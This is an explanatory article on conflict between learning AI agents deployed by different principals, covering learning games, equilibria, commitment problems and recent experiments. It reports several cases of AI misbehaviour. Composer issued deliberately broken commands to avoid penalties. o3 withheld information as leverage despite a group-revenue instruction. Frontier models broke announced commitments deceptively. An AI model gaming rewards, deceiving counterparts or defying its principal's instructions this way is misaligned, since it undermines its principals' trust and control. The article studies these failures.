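# Conflict between learning agents deployed by different principals, and how the choice of agent design can avoid it

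## Principals, learning agents and the game of choosing an agent

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on somebody's behalf, such as buying, negotiating, driving or writing code. Its *principal* is the person, company or state that it acts for and that chooses its design. Many agents keep learning after their principals deploy them, and they increasingly deal with agents that serve someone else. Two such agents can each do a good job for their own principal and still harm each other, until they reach an outcome that both principals like less than another that was available. Such an outcome is a *conflict*, and it can happen without malice or malfunction.

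One line of research on preventing such conflicts focuses on each principal's choice of which agent to deploy. An agent's performance depends on the other agents it encounters, so no principal can choose well without considering the others' choices. The principals are therefore playing a game in which each one's move is its choice of agent.

A small market among staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates this dependence. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and Claude agents did all the haggling without human sign-off. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market that randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One employee's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65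 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Prices also depended on the buyer's agent. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Some of that gap may come from differences in the goods, but Anthropic estimates that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less for the same item. An employee choosing an agent for this market would therefore have needed to know which agents everybody else was using.

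### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with choices of this kind. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024) expect it to provide the tools for analysing how advanced AI agents interact, though they add that these agents differ in some ways from the players the theory has traditionally studied. A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a *payoff* for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player.

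The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, a paper of 2020, used these payoffs, with player 1's number first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

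All the payoffs are negative or zero, so 0 is the best possible result. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, and because the game is symmetrical, the same is true for player 2. Both players therefore defect and get −2 each, although they would each have got −1 if both had cooperated.

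Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from −2 to −3. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection while the other keeps cooperating rises from −1 to 0. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

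Mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not *Pareto-optimal*. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation helps both players. The lopsided outcomes are Pareto-optimal because the player who got −3 can only improve at the expense of the player who got 0, so a Pareto-optimal outcome need not be fair.

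A player's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A single round has only one situation, so a policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma is one number, the probability of cooperating. When the game is repeated, a policy can also depend on what happened in the previous round. A simple policy of this kind consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. *Tit-for-tat*, the best-known policy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action.

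### What counts as learning

A *learning algorithm* is a rule that sets an agent's current policy based on the history of play so far. In Clifton and Riché's version, the history is the full record of situations, actions and rewards, and the algorithm, written σ (sigma), maps that record to the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine how the agent acts. The policy produces an action, the action brings a reward, both are added to the record, and the algorithm runs again.

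In a neural network those numbers are the weights, the strengths of the connections, and the most obvious way for an agent to learn is for its weights to change. This happens in commercial products such as Composer, the coding model in the programming tool Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they retrain it by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Each cycle takes about five hours. Their system collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, tests the new version and deploys it.

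An agent can also learn without any change to its weights. A language model's output depends on the text it is given, so it can respond to a record of its dealings with a counterpart. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this in small sequence models, which predict the next item in a series as a language model predicts the next word. They trained a model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against randomly picked policies, each defined by five numbers. The model had to infer what kind of opponent it faced from its moves alone. When the researchers then tested it against particular fixed policies, its play shifted within a single run of 100 rounds towards whatever earned the most against each one.

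Weis and colleagues argue that such adaptation "in context" functions as a learning algorithm that is faster than retraining, and that the large models behind today's agents do it naturally. An agent's behaviour can therefore change after deployment even if its principal has frozen its weights. The agent may act differently in its fortieth exchange with a counterpart than in its first, partly because of how the counterpart has behaved.

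### Two games, one above the other

Clifton and Riché distinguish two games that are easy to confuse. The agents play the *base game*, which consists of the environment, the actions and policies available to each agent, and the rewards. The base game can be a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a marketplace or a road network.

The principals play the *learning game*, which some papers call a meta-game or deployment game. It runs as follows:

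1. Each principal picks a learning algorithm, without knowing what the other has picked.
2. The agents enter the base game and play, and each one's algorithm updates its policy as the history grows. The principals do not step in again.
3. Each principal receives the average reward that its agent collects over the long run.

A move in the learning game is thus an entire agent, together with everything it would do in response to anything that might happen. The full list of agents deployed, one per principal, is an *agent profile*. If the principals choose the algorithms σ₁ and σ₂, the payoff to principal *i* is

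Vᵢ(σ₁, σ₂) = lim inf (as T → ∞) of (1/T) × E[Rᵢ(1) + Rᵢ(2) + … + Rᵢ(T)]

Rᵢ(t) is the reward to agent *i* in round t. E stands for expected value, an average over chance, which is needed because policies and environments can both be random. The formula averages the rewards over T rounds as T grows without end. The "lim inf" is a form of limit that still works if this running average never settles down. It is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning.

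The idea of treating a learning algorithm as a move in a game long predates current agents. In a 2003 conference paper, *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz required the learning algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium with one another. Game theorists who studied learning had mostly asked whether simple rules of adjustment would lead people to an equilibrium of the base game if everyone followed them. That assumption was fair for people, who are built much alike. In the longer journal version, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) objected that it makes little sense for artificial agents. Designers who work separately have no reason to build in the same algorithm, so choosing one is "a basic action we take in a game" against the other designers. Clifton and Riché applied this framing to agents built from neural networks, and proposed agents that pursue the principals' joint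 welfare and punish a counterpart that does not.

Real deployments are more complicated than the three steps. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, so they changed its reward function. In the learning game, that is a principal moving a second time. Principals may also misjudge what an agent has earned them. In Project Deal, 28 employees had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. Of these, 11 preferred their results with Haiku, although Haiku got worse prices on average.

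### A learning game over ten rounds

In this example, the base game is the Prisoner's Dilemma above, played ten times, and each principal chooses between two algorithms, *always defect* and *tit-for-tat*. Neither learns much, since always defect ignores the history and tit-for-tat uses only the last round. Both still count as learning algorithms here because they map a history to behaviour, and they keep the arithmetic short.

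Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate in the first round and then copy each other, so they cooperate in all ten rounds and each averages −1 per round. Two agents that always defect average −2. In a mixed pair, the tit-for-tat agent cooperates in round one and gets −3 while the defector gets 0. Tit-for-tat then copies the defection, and both get −2 in each of the remaining nine rounds. The totals are −21 for tit-for-tat and −18 for the defector, or −2.1 and −1.8 per round.

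| | Principal 2 deploys tit-for-tat | Principal 2 deploys always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 deploys tit-for-tat** | −1, −1 | −2.1, −1.8 |
| **Principal 1 deploys always defect** | −1.8, −2.1 | −2, −2 |

The learning game is a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a principal who deploys tit-for-tat, the best reply is tit-for-tat, since −1 beats −1.8. The defector's gain in the first round does not make up for nine rounds of retaliation. Against a principal who deploys always defect, the best reply is always defect, because −2 beats −2.1. The game therefore has two equilibria in which each principal picks one algorithm for certain, and both principals do better in the one where they deploy tit-for-tat. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on these problems, discusses the Stag Hunt alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma in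 its short analysis of social dilemmas.

Deploying tit-for-tat has a higher expected payoff than deploying always defect if the probability p that the other principal deploys tit-for-tat is above one ninth. The expected payoff per round is −1 × p − 2.1 × (1 − p) for tit-for-tat and −1.8 × p − 2 × (1 − p) for always defect. The threshold is low because, compared with always defect, tit-for-tat loses only a tenth of a point per round when the other principal deploys always defect and gains eight tenths when the other principal deploys tit-for-tat.

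The result depends on which algorithms the principals can choose from. If they can also choose a third, which plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, a pair of tit-for-tat agents is no longer an equilibrium. Against plain tit-for-tat, the third algorithm gets −1 in each of the first nine rounds and 0 in the last, an average of −0.9 instead of −1. The long-run average in the formula for V removes this advantage, because an endless game has no last round to exploit. It also removes the defector's advantage in the mixed pair, because the averages over T rounds, −2 + 2/T for the defector and −2 − 1/T for tit-for-tat, both approach −2 as T grows. A *learning equilibrium* is an agent profile in which no principal would gain by deploying a different agent, given the others.

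Nobody can fill in such a table by hand for agents that learn. Clifton and Riché simulated each pair of algorithms playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 4,000 steps, ran each simulation ten times, and entered the average rewards in the cells.

### The assumption of a loyal agent

The learning game treats the rewards an agent collects as its principal's payoff. This assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its principal values, and real agents fall short of that. Composer, for instance, learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues had been discarding examples with broken commands from the training data, so the model was never penalized for such failures.

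Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, call an agent's failure to act on its principal's preferences a problem of *control*, and the failure of agents to work well together a problem of *cooperation*. Assuming that agents are loyal removes the control problem, so that cooperation can be studied alone. Loyal agents can still fail to cooperate well. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent shares its principal's preferences perfectly and plays its best response, a game's only equilibrium can be almost as bad for the principals as the game allows.

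Their introductory example is a milder case. Two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beach road. A car that takes the autobahn when its passenger would have preferred the beach road has a control problem. Suppose instead that both passengers value the trip exactly as their cars do. The autobahn is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, because it yields 3 rather than 2 if the other car takes the autobahn, and 6 rather than 0 if the other takes the beach road. Both cars therefore take the autobahn and each passenger gets 3, although each would have averaged 4 if the cars had taken turns on it.

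## Why agents that serve their principals well can still end in conflict

The two cars that both take the autobahn are in a mild conflict. Agents are in conflict, as the word is used here, if they make one another worse off while acting as designed and if every principal would have preferred another available outcome. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* uses only the second condition and applies it *ex post*, judging an outcome by how things turned out, so a gamble that looked sensible beforehand can still end in conflict.

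Suppose two freight companies share a loading dock, and each has an agent that schedules its trucks. Each agent sends trucks early to hold the dock and parks others across the exit so that its rival cannot do the same. Both companies lose three hours a day, although taking turns would have cost each of them only one. That is a conflict. Small changes to the story turn it into something else:

- **Competition.** The dock's owner auctions a single early slot, and the company that needs it more outbids the other. The loser has to wait, but giving it the slot would hurt the winner, and a lower price would hurt the owner. No other outcome is better for everyone.
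- **Accident.** One agent's clock runs an hour slow, so its truck arrives at the wrong time and blocks the other. Both companies lose, and repairing the clock solves the problem whatever the other agent is like.
- **Disloyalty.** A developer has trained one agent to maximise the number of dockings, and it fills the dock with half-empty trucks that its own company does not want to send. A loyal agent would stop.

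In the original story, each company would approve of its own agent's moves, given what the other agent is doing. There is no faulty clock to repair or disloyal agent to replace.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for worrying about such outcomes rests on four premises:

1. The principals' aims are partly opposed.
2. Different developers design the agents separately.
3. The agents go on changing after deployment.
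4. What each principal gets depends on the whole agent profile.

The conclusion is that a principal cannot show, by testing its own agent alone, that the agent will stay out of conflict.

The word "partly" matters in the first premise. If the principals' aims were wholly opposed, no outcome could be better for both than another. If their aims coincided, neither would gain from the other's loss. Most business falls between these extremes. In Project Deal, for example, buyers and sellers disagreed about prices, but both wanted a sale.

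The second premise is less secure than it looks, because many companies build their agents on the same few models. In Project Deal, for example, Claude negotiated for both the buyer and the seller in every sale. But agents from different providers do differ in ways that matter. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents announced their moves before making them. Some models treated an announcement as a binding commitment, while others treated it as *cheap talk*, the game theory term for statements that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. This mismatch produced payoff gaps in the first round that lasted through all ten rounds. Separately designed agents may also expect different equilibria or apply different standards of fairness.

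The third premise is already true of Composer and of language models that adapt in context. The argument holds without it, though, because two agents that never change can block each other's trucks forever. Continued change also makes test results go out of date.

The conclusion depends mainly on the fourth premise. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat was the better choice against itself and the worse one against always defect, so a test against only one of them would have misled its principal. A principal can still limit its losses by examining only its own agent. Always defect, for example, never averages less than −2 against any opponent, and its principal can work that out without knowing anything about the other side. But the principal cannot learn this way whether the two sides will avoid conflict. Always defect has the higher guaranteed minimum of the two agents here, yet two copies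 of it defect against each other in every round.

Testing agents in pairs is possible but soon becomes laborious. Ten agents make 55 pairings if each also meets a copy of itself, and a market may bring together many more than two agents at once. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that, even for far more powerful systems, aligning each one does not sufficiently address the risk of a catastrophic bargaining failure between them.

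### Incentives to defect

These premises make conflict possible, but they do not explain why sensible agents would let it happen. Political scientists face the same question about war. Fighting destroys resources, so some division of the original resources would usually leave both sides better off than war does. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle. It builds on 1995 work by James Fearon, who traced war between rational states to private information, an inability to commit, and stakes that cannot be divided.

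The simplest cause is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agents of two companies use the same data service, which slows down under load. Each agent can send requests at a moderate or a heavy rate. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both choose moderate and 2 if both choose heavy. If only one chooses heavy, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Heavy use is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

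*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* splits the temptation to defect into two quantities. *Greed* is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, which is 4 − 3 = 1 in the data-service example. *Fear* is what it saves by defecting against a defector, which is 2 − 1 = 1. A Stag Hunt has fear but no greed, so reassuring each side that the other will cooperate is enough. Where there is greed, reassurance makes defection more attractive, so somebody has to penalize defection. In the data-service example, a charge of 1.5 for heavy use would remove both motives. It would lower the payoff of heavy use from 4 to 2.5 against a cooperator and from 2 to 0.5 against a defector, below the 3 and 1 that an agent gets by cooperating.

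Clifton counts the Prisoner's Dilemma as a failure of commitment, since a binding contract to cooperate would solve it. It is still useful to distinguish it from other commitment failures, because repeated play doesn't solve them all. Repeated play can remove the temptation to defect today, as it did for the two tit-for-tat agents, but it does not help if one side will soon be strong enough to ignore its promise.

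### Settlements that will not last

Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. A war destroys a tenth of the remaining yield, and the winner takes the rest. The older power would win a war this year with probability 0.8. Its rival is growing fast, so by next year that probability will drop to 0.2.

If the older power attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 180 = 144, which leaves 36 for the rival. A peaceful split of 150 to 50 would be better for both. To collect 150, the older power would have to take all 100 this year and another 50 next year. But by then the rival could expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 from a war over the remaining 100, so it would no longer settle for 50. Under peace, the older power can count on at most 100 this year and 28 next year, or 128 in total, so it attacks. The rival would gladly have committed to accepting 50, since it now expects only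 36, but it has no way to do so.

Both sides know all the numbers in this example, so better information would not prevent the war, but a slower shift in power would. If the older power's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, the rival could expect 54 from a war next year. The older power could then keep 46 next year and 146 in all, which is more than the 144 it expects from attacking.

Powell argues that preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over assets that confer power all involve large, rapid shifts of this kind. He also argues that private information cannot explain every war. He gives the example of Britain, which grew more certain in 1939 that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and still fought.

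Commitment is also a problem when the stakes cannot be divided. Suppose a holy site is worth 100 to each of two states, one state would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would suffer 10 in damage from the war. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker. A lottery for the site with the same odds is worth 60 and 40, so before the draw both states prefer it to war. But the loser of the draw gets nothing, and could still expect 50 from a war if it is the stronger state or 30 if it is the weaker, so it has a reason to fight unless something binds it to accept the result.

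Writers on AI expect power to shift quickly. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* says that rapid and discontinuous increases in AI capabilities are a source of commitment problems between people and AI systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Commercial agents may face a milder form of the problem, because an agent may be retrained after it agrees to a deal and before it has to keep it.

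### Private information and differing priors

An agent has private information when it knows something relevant to a conflict that its counterpart does not, such as its own strength. Suppose 100 is at stake, a fight would destroy 20, and a challenger's chance of winning is either 30% or 70%. A weak challenger expects 24 from fighting and a strong one expects 56. The defender can avoid a fight with either type by offering 56, which leaves it 44. If it offers only 24, it keeps 76 when the challenger is weak but has to fight when the challenger is strong, and it expects 24 from that fight. A defender that thinks the two types equally likely expects 50 from the low offer, so it makes that offer. Half the time this leads to a fight, even though both sides would have preferred a settlement. A strong challenger cannot prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would announce the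 same thing.

The defender's odds may be accurate in that example. Another danger arises if the two sides start from different odds. An agent's *prior* is the probability it assigns to something before it has evidence about the case at hand. Two separately built agents can have different priors without either being unreasonable.

Clifton gives an example in which this leads to disaster. One agent, the Threatener, demands a payment from another, the Target. The Target cannot tell whether the Threatener has committed itself to carrying out its threat if refused or is bluffing. Suppose the Target loses 10 by paying and 100 if the threat is carried out. If it believes the threat is real with probability p, it expects to lose 100 × p by refusing, so it pays when p is above 0.1.

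Carrying out the threat would hurt the Threatener too, so it commits itself only if it expects the Target to pay. To predict that, it needs to estimate the Target's p. Suppose it assumes that the Target's p is 0.3, the same as its own, when it is really 0.05. The Threatener calculates that the Target would lose 30 on average by refusing, so it expects to be paid and commits itself. The Target calculates that it would lose only 5 on average, less than the 10 it would lose by paying, and refuses. The Threatener then carries out the threat, and both do worse than if it had never made one.

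This happens whenever the Threatener's prior is above 0.1 and the Target's is below it. It cannot happen if they share a prior. If both use 0.3, the Target pays, and if both use 0.05, the Threatener does not commit itself. But a shared prior does not protect the Target from extortion, since the Target still loses 10 when both use 0.3.

Principals could agree in advance on how their agents should form such estimates, for instance by applying a fixed rule to data that both sides have seen. Asking the agents to report their own estimates would be less reliable, because the Target gains by understating p.

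### Why more observation may not help

Agents with different priors may still disagree after watching each other for a long time, because several models of a counterpart can fit everything it has done so far. A model is *unidentifiable* if some other model predicts exactly the same observations, and *weakly identifiable* if the available data can hardly distinguish it from another model.

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, a 2021 working paper by Clifton, illustrates this with the ultimatum game. A Proposer offers a Responder a share of a pot. If the Responder accepts, they divide the pot as proposed, and if it rejects, both get nothing. Suppose a Responder has always rejected offers below a fifth of the pot. It may dislike unfair treatment for its own sake, or be building a reputation that will bring better offers later.

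In Clifton's model, any offer below 0.4 of the pot counts as unfair. F is how much the Responder dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and I is how much it expects to gain in future by rejecting one. It accepts an unfair offer s only if

s > F + I

The Responder's behaviour depends only on the sum of F and I. A "fairness" model with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 and a "reputation" model with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15 both give a threshold of 0.2, so even a million more rounds would not show which model is right.

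Now suppose a Proposer meets this Responder in a game that both know is the last. Reputation no longer has any value, so the term I drops out. The fairness model predicts that the Responder will accept anything above 0.15, and the reputation model predicts anything above 0.05. A Proposer whose prior gives the reputation model 90% expects about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from an offer just above 0.05. An offer just above 0.15 is safe under both models but yields only about 0.85. The Proposer therefore makes the lower offer, and if the fairness model is true, the Responder rejects it and both get nothing. A Proposer that gave each model 50% would expect only about 0.475 from the lower offer and would make the safe one.

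Threats raise the same difficulty. An agent that has refused many small demands may have refused on principle or to deter later ones, so others can't tell from its record how it will respond to one large threat when it has no future dealings to protect. Clifton adds that identifiability is a worse problem among strategic agents than in ordinary inference about preferences, because each agent may have to model the other's model of itself, and some agents deliberately act to hide what they are like.

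### Would very capable agents avoid conflict?

Because a conflict always leaves a better deal unused, one could object that agents far more capable than people would notice that deal and find a way to reach it. For example, they could agree on who would probably win a fight and divide the stakes accordingly. Clifton describes how artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broadly human abilities or better, might do this, either by letting their counterparts inspect copies of them or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. The objection has some theoretical support. An equilibrium without conflict always exists if agents can make commitments that depend on one another's and can reveal private information on condition that nobody exploits it.

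Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, give three reasons why capable agents might still fight. First, early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine each other's workings or design a trustworthy successor. Second, an agent that takes the time to make itself transparent may fall dangerously behind a rival that does not. Third, there may be limits on what any agent can compute. If an agent can learn how willing a complex counterpart is to fight only by running computationally demanding simulations of it, disclosure may never be practical.

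The agents also may not play a peaceful equilibrium even if one exists. Two agents that can commit perfectly can each commit to a demand before learning the other's, and the demands may be incompatible. Partial improvements in the ability to commit could even make conflict worse, because agents that can make more credible threats may make more of them.

The objection depends on both sides disliking fighting. Suppose they have equal chances of winning a fight over 100 units that would destroy 20 of them, so each expects 40. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better for both. If one side counts every unit the other gets as half a unit lost, it will reject anything below about 47, and the range of possible deals shrinks by a third. If it cares only about reducing what the other gets, the range disappears. Clifton suggests that training could produce such preferences by selecting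 agents for their scores relative to opponents, which rewards an agent for giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's.

The objection is convincing for agents that already have all the necessary abilities and no desire to cause harm, but much less convincing for agents that acquire those abilities one at a time while competing with others. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* concludes that developers cannot safely leave the problem to the AI systems.

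### Experiments with language models

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether greater capability is enough to make models cooperate better when they have nothing to fight over. They tested eight models, mostly from 2025. Ten copies of the same model played for 20 rounds. Each copy always had two tasks to complete, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other copies. A public directory listed who held what. Requests were free, and copies kept any information they sent. All ten had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue, although each copy earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted.

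A simple script that always asked, sent and submitted completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, and OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, but the more capable o3 completed only 17%. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. In its private notes, o3 explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage 39% of the time, and it once described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. The evidence on o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95% of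 requests in the ordinary game but fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when the requests became automatic, so something other than a settled habit of withholding may explain its results.

None of the three causes of conflict explains o3's result. It lost nothing by helping, needed no promise in return, and could look up who held what. All the copies also had the same instruction, so in Sourbut, Hammond and Wood's terms this was a failure of control. The result still matters for conflict, because a model that bargains where bargaining can only do harm may do the same on behalf of a principal. A small bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, almost tripled o3's output.

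Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave agents conflicting aims. Two agents drew on shared resources for private projects, such as one that turned three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. In each of four rounds, each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in every pairing. The study used only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information.

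The agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds. Consistent with the first premise, the figure was 6.9% when their aims were fully compatible and 24.7% when they clashed most. The second premise had less support, because separate design makes outcomes harder to predict but does not always make them worse. Where aims clashed most, Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each model played a copy of itself.

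To measure the effect of private information, Yao and colleagues showed both agents all the projects in 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini. The share of rounds with excessive orders fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, so private information accounted for about a third of these failures. The share with broken agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. Some agents apparently forgot a division they had proposed, while others abandoned it when they noticed a more rewarding option. Only the latter looks like defection, and it was often unwise, because taking more than the agreed share leaves both agents with nothing unless there is supply to spare. A language model identified the broken agreements from transcripts, and its labels matched human ones only moderately well. The experiment could not produce anything like a preventive war, because the pool was the same size in every round and neither agent grew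 stronger.

Shi and colleagues designed their experiment to separate planned deception from a change of mind. Three frontier models played six games of ten rounds, and in each round an agent recorded a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the departures from what an agent announced were already in its private plan. This fits the first cause, an incentive to defect with nothing to make the announcement binding. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, however, the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and depart from nearly all its announcements in another, so a principal that had checked its agent's honesty in only one game would have learned little about the others.

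## When no principal gains by deploying a different agent

Since testing one agent alone cannot show whether it will stay out of conflict, a principal needs a standard that applies to the whole agent profile. Learning equilibrium is such a standard. A profile (σ₁, σ₂) is a learning equilibrium if

V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every σ₁′ in Σ₁, and

V₂(σ₁, σ₂′) ≤ V₂(σ₁, σ₂) for every σ₂′ in Σ₂

V is the long-run average reward, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the sets of learning algorithms that the two principals can choose from. σ₁′ is an algorithm that principal 1 might deploy instead of σ₁, and σ₂′ is one that principal 2 might deploy instead of σ₂. The inequalities mean that the profile (σ₁, σ₂) is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game. Clifton and Riché state the condition for a single base game. Brafman and Tennenholtz require the inequalities to hold in every game of a given class, because their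 agents start without knowing the payoffs.

A learning equilibrium works like a self-enforcing contract. Suppose two companies agree on which agents to deploy, but no court will uphold the agreement and neither company can check what the other has deployed. If the agreed agents form a learning equilibrium, neither company gains by secretly deploying a different one. Otherwise, at least one company would gain by switching, and the other would be unwise to rely on the agreement.

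A pair of tit-for-tat agents passes this test in the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that defects against tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round, −2 in each further round of defection, and −3 in the round when it returns to cooperation. It therefore averages at most −1.5 over these rounds, or −2 in the long run if it never returns to cooperation. Steady cooperation yields −1 per round, so no algorithm can do better against tit-for-tat in the long run.

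### Weaker standards

If a principal instead picks the agent that does best against a fixed set of test opponents, a rival principal may be able to exploit it. Suppose the test opponents all play tit-for-tat. An agent that always cooperates then gets −1 against each, the best possible score. But a rival principal that knew about this agent would deploy one that always defects, leaving the cooperating agent with −3.

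A larger test set does not solve the problem. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe two opponents that fix their behaviour permanently after seeing the agent's first move. One cooperates forever if the agent began by cooperating and defects forever if it began by defecting. The other does the reverse. With the payoffs used here, the right first move lets the agent defect against a permanent cooperator and average 0, while the wrong one leaves it facing a permanent defector and averaging −2. The agent cannot tell the two opponents apart before that move, so no agent can do as well as possible against both.

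Researchers who study learning in games more often require only that play converge to a Nash equilibrium of the base game. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) is a recent example. In its model, players form beliefs about one another's policies, respond almost optimally, and test those beliefs against what they observe. They also occasionally abandon accurate beliefs, more often when their payoffs are low. Wang and Wu prove that play settles close to equilibria that favour the worst-off player. Under suitable conditions, firms choosing how much to produce each end up earning more than the competitive profit.

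That result assumes that every firm follows the rule. Wang and Wu also find that a player whose version of the rule makes it quicker to abandon its beliefs can steer play towards equilibria that give it a higher payoff. A firm might therefore gain by adjusting its own agent, even though play would still end in an equilibrium of the base game.

Good results in self-play, where an agent meets a copy of itself, are not a safer guide. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines an algorithm that leads copies of itself to the highest total payoff in a broad class of games. Each agent is either "content" and nearly always repeats its last action, or "discontent" and acts at random. The higher its payoff, the more likely a discontent agent is to become content. Two copies learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each agent 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect.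 If only one defects, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.

Shah and Marden then replace one copy with an agent that rarely stays content with less than its maximum payoff. The new agent's random moves keep unsettling the other agent until the new agent defects while the other cooperates, which is the only outcome that satisfies the new agent. Its principal gets 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the other principal gets nothing.

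### Two selfish learners that settle on defection

Suppose both principals deploy naive selfish learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the two agents learn to defect, averaging −2 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so the agents have met the usual standard for convergence. Whether the principals' choice of learners is also a learning equilibrium depends on what those learners can learn.

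If the learners can take account of the previous round, each could discover that its move affects what its counterpart does next. Suppose principal 1 switches to tit-for-tat. The remaining learner tries various patterns of play and averages −2 per round from steady defection, −1.5 from alternation and −1 from steady cooperation. Once it settles on cooperation, both principals get −1 per round. Principal 1 has gained one point per round by deploying an agent that rewards cooperation, so the original pair was not a learning equilibrium.

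The switch achieves nothing if the remaining learner only compares actions within a round. Defection always earns one point more in a round, so the learner keeps defecting, and the best reply is to defect too. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) works out when two learners of a related kind are in equilibrium. These learners have *no swap regret*: in the long run, they could not have earned noticeably more by consistently replacing one action with another against the same moves. A principal gains nothing by abandoning such a learner if the principal already gets as much as it could by committing to a fixed mix of actions and letting the other side reply optimally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the optimal reply to any mix is to defect, so the best commitment is also to defect, which yields the −2 that the learners already get.

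The Prisoner's Dilemma is a favourable case for such learners. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost all games with no equilibrium where each player picks one action for certain, at least one principal would do significantly better by deploying a different agent.

### Efficient learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that a learning equilibrium exists for all repeated two-player games with *perfect monitoring*, in which each agent sees both agents' actions and both payoffs after every round. The agents know which actions are available but start with no knowledge of the payoffs. If there are k actions each, the algorithm works as follows:

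1. Agent 1 plays its first action k times, then its second action k times, and so on. Meanwhile agent 2 cycles through all of its actions. After k² rounds they have tried every combination and know the whole game.
2. Both agents compute a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game and play it from then on. If there are several, a rule that they share picks one.
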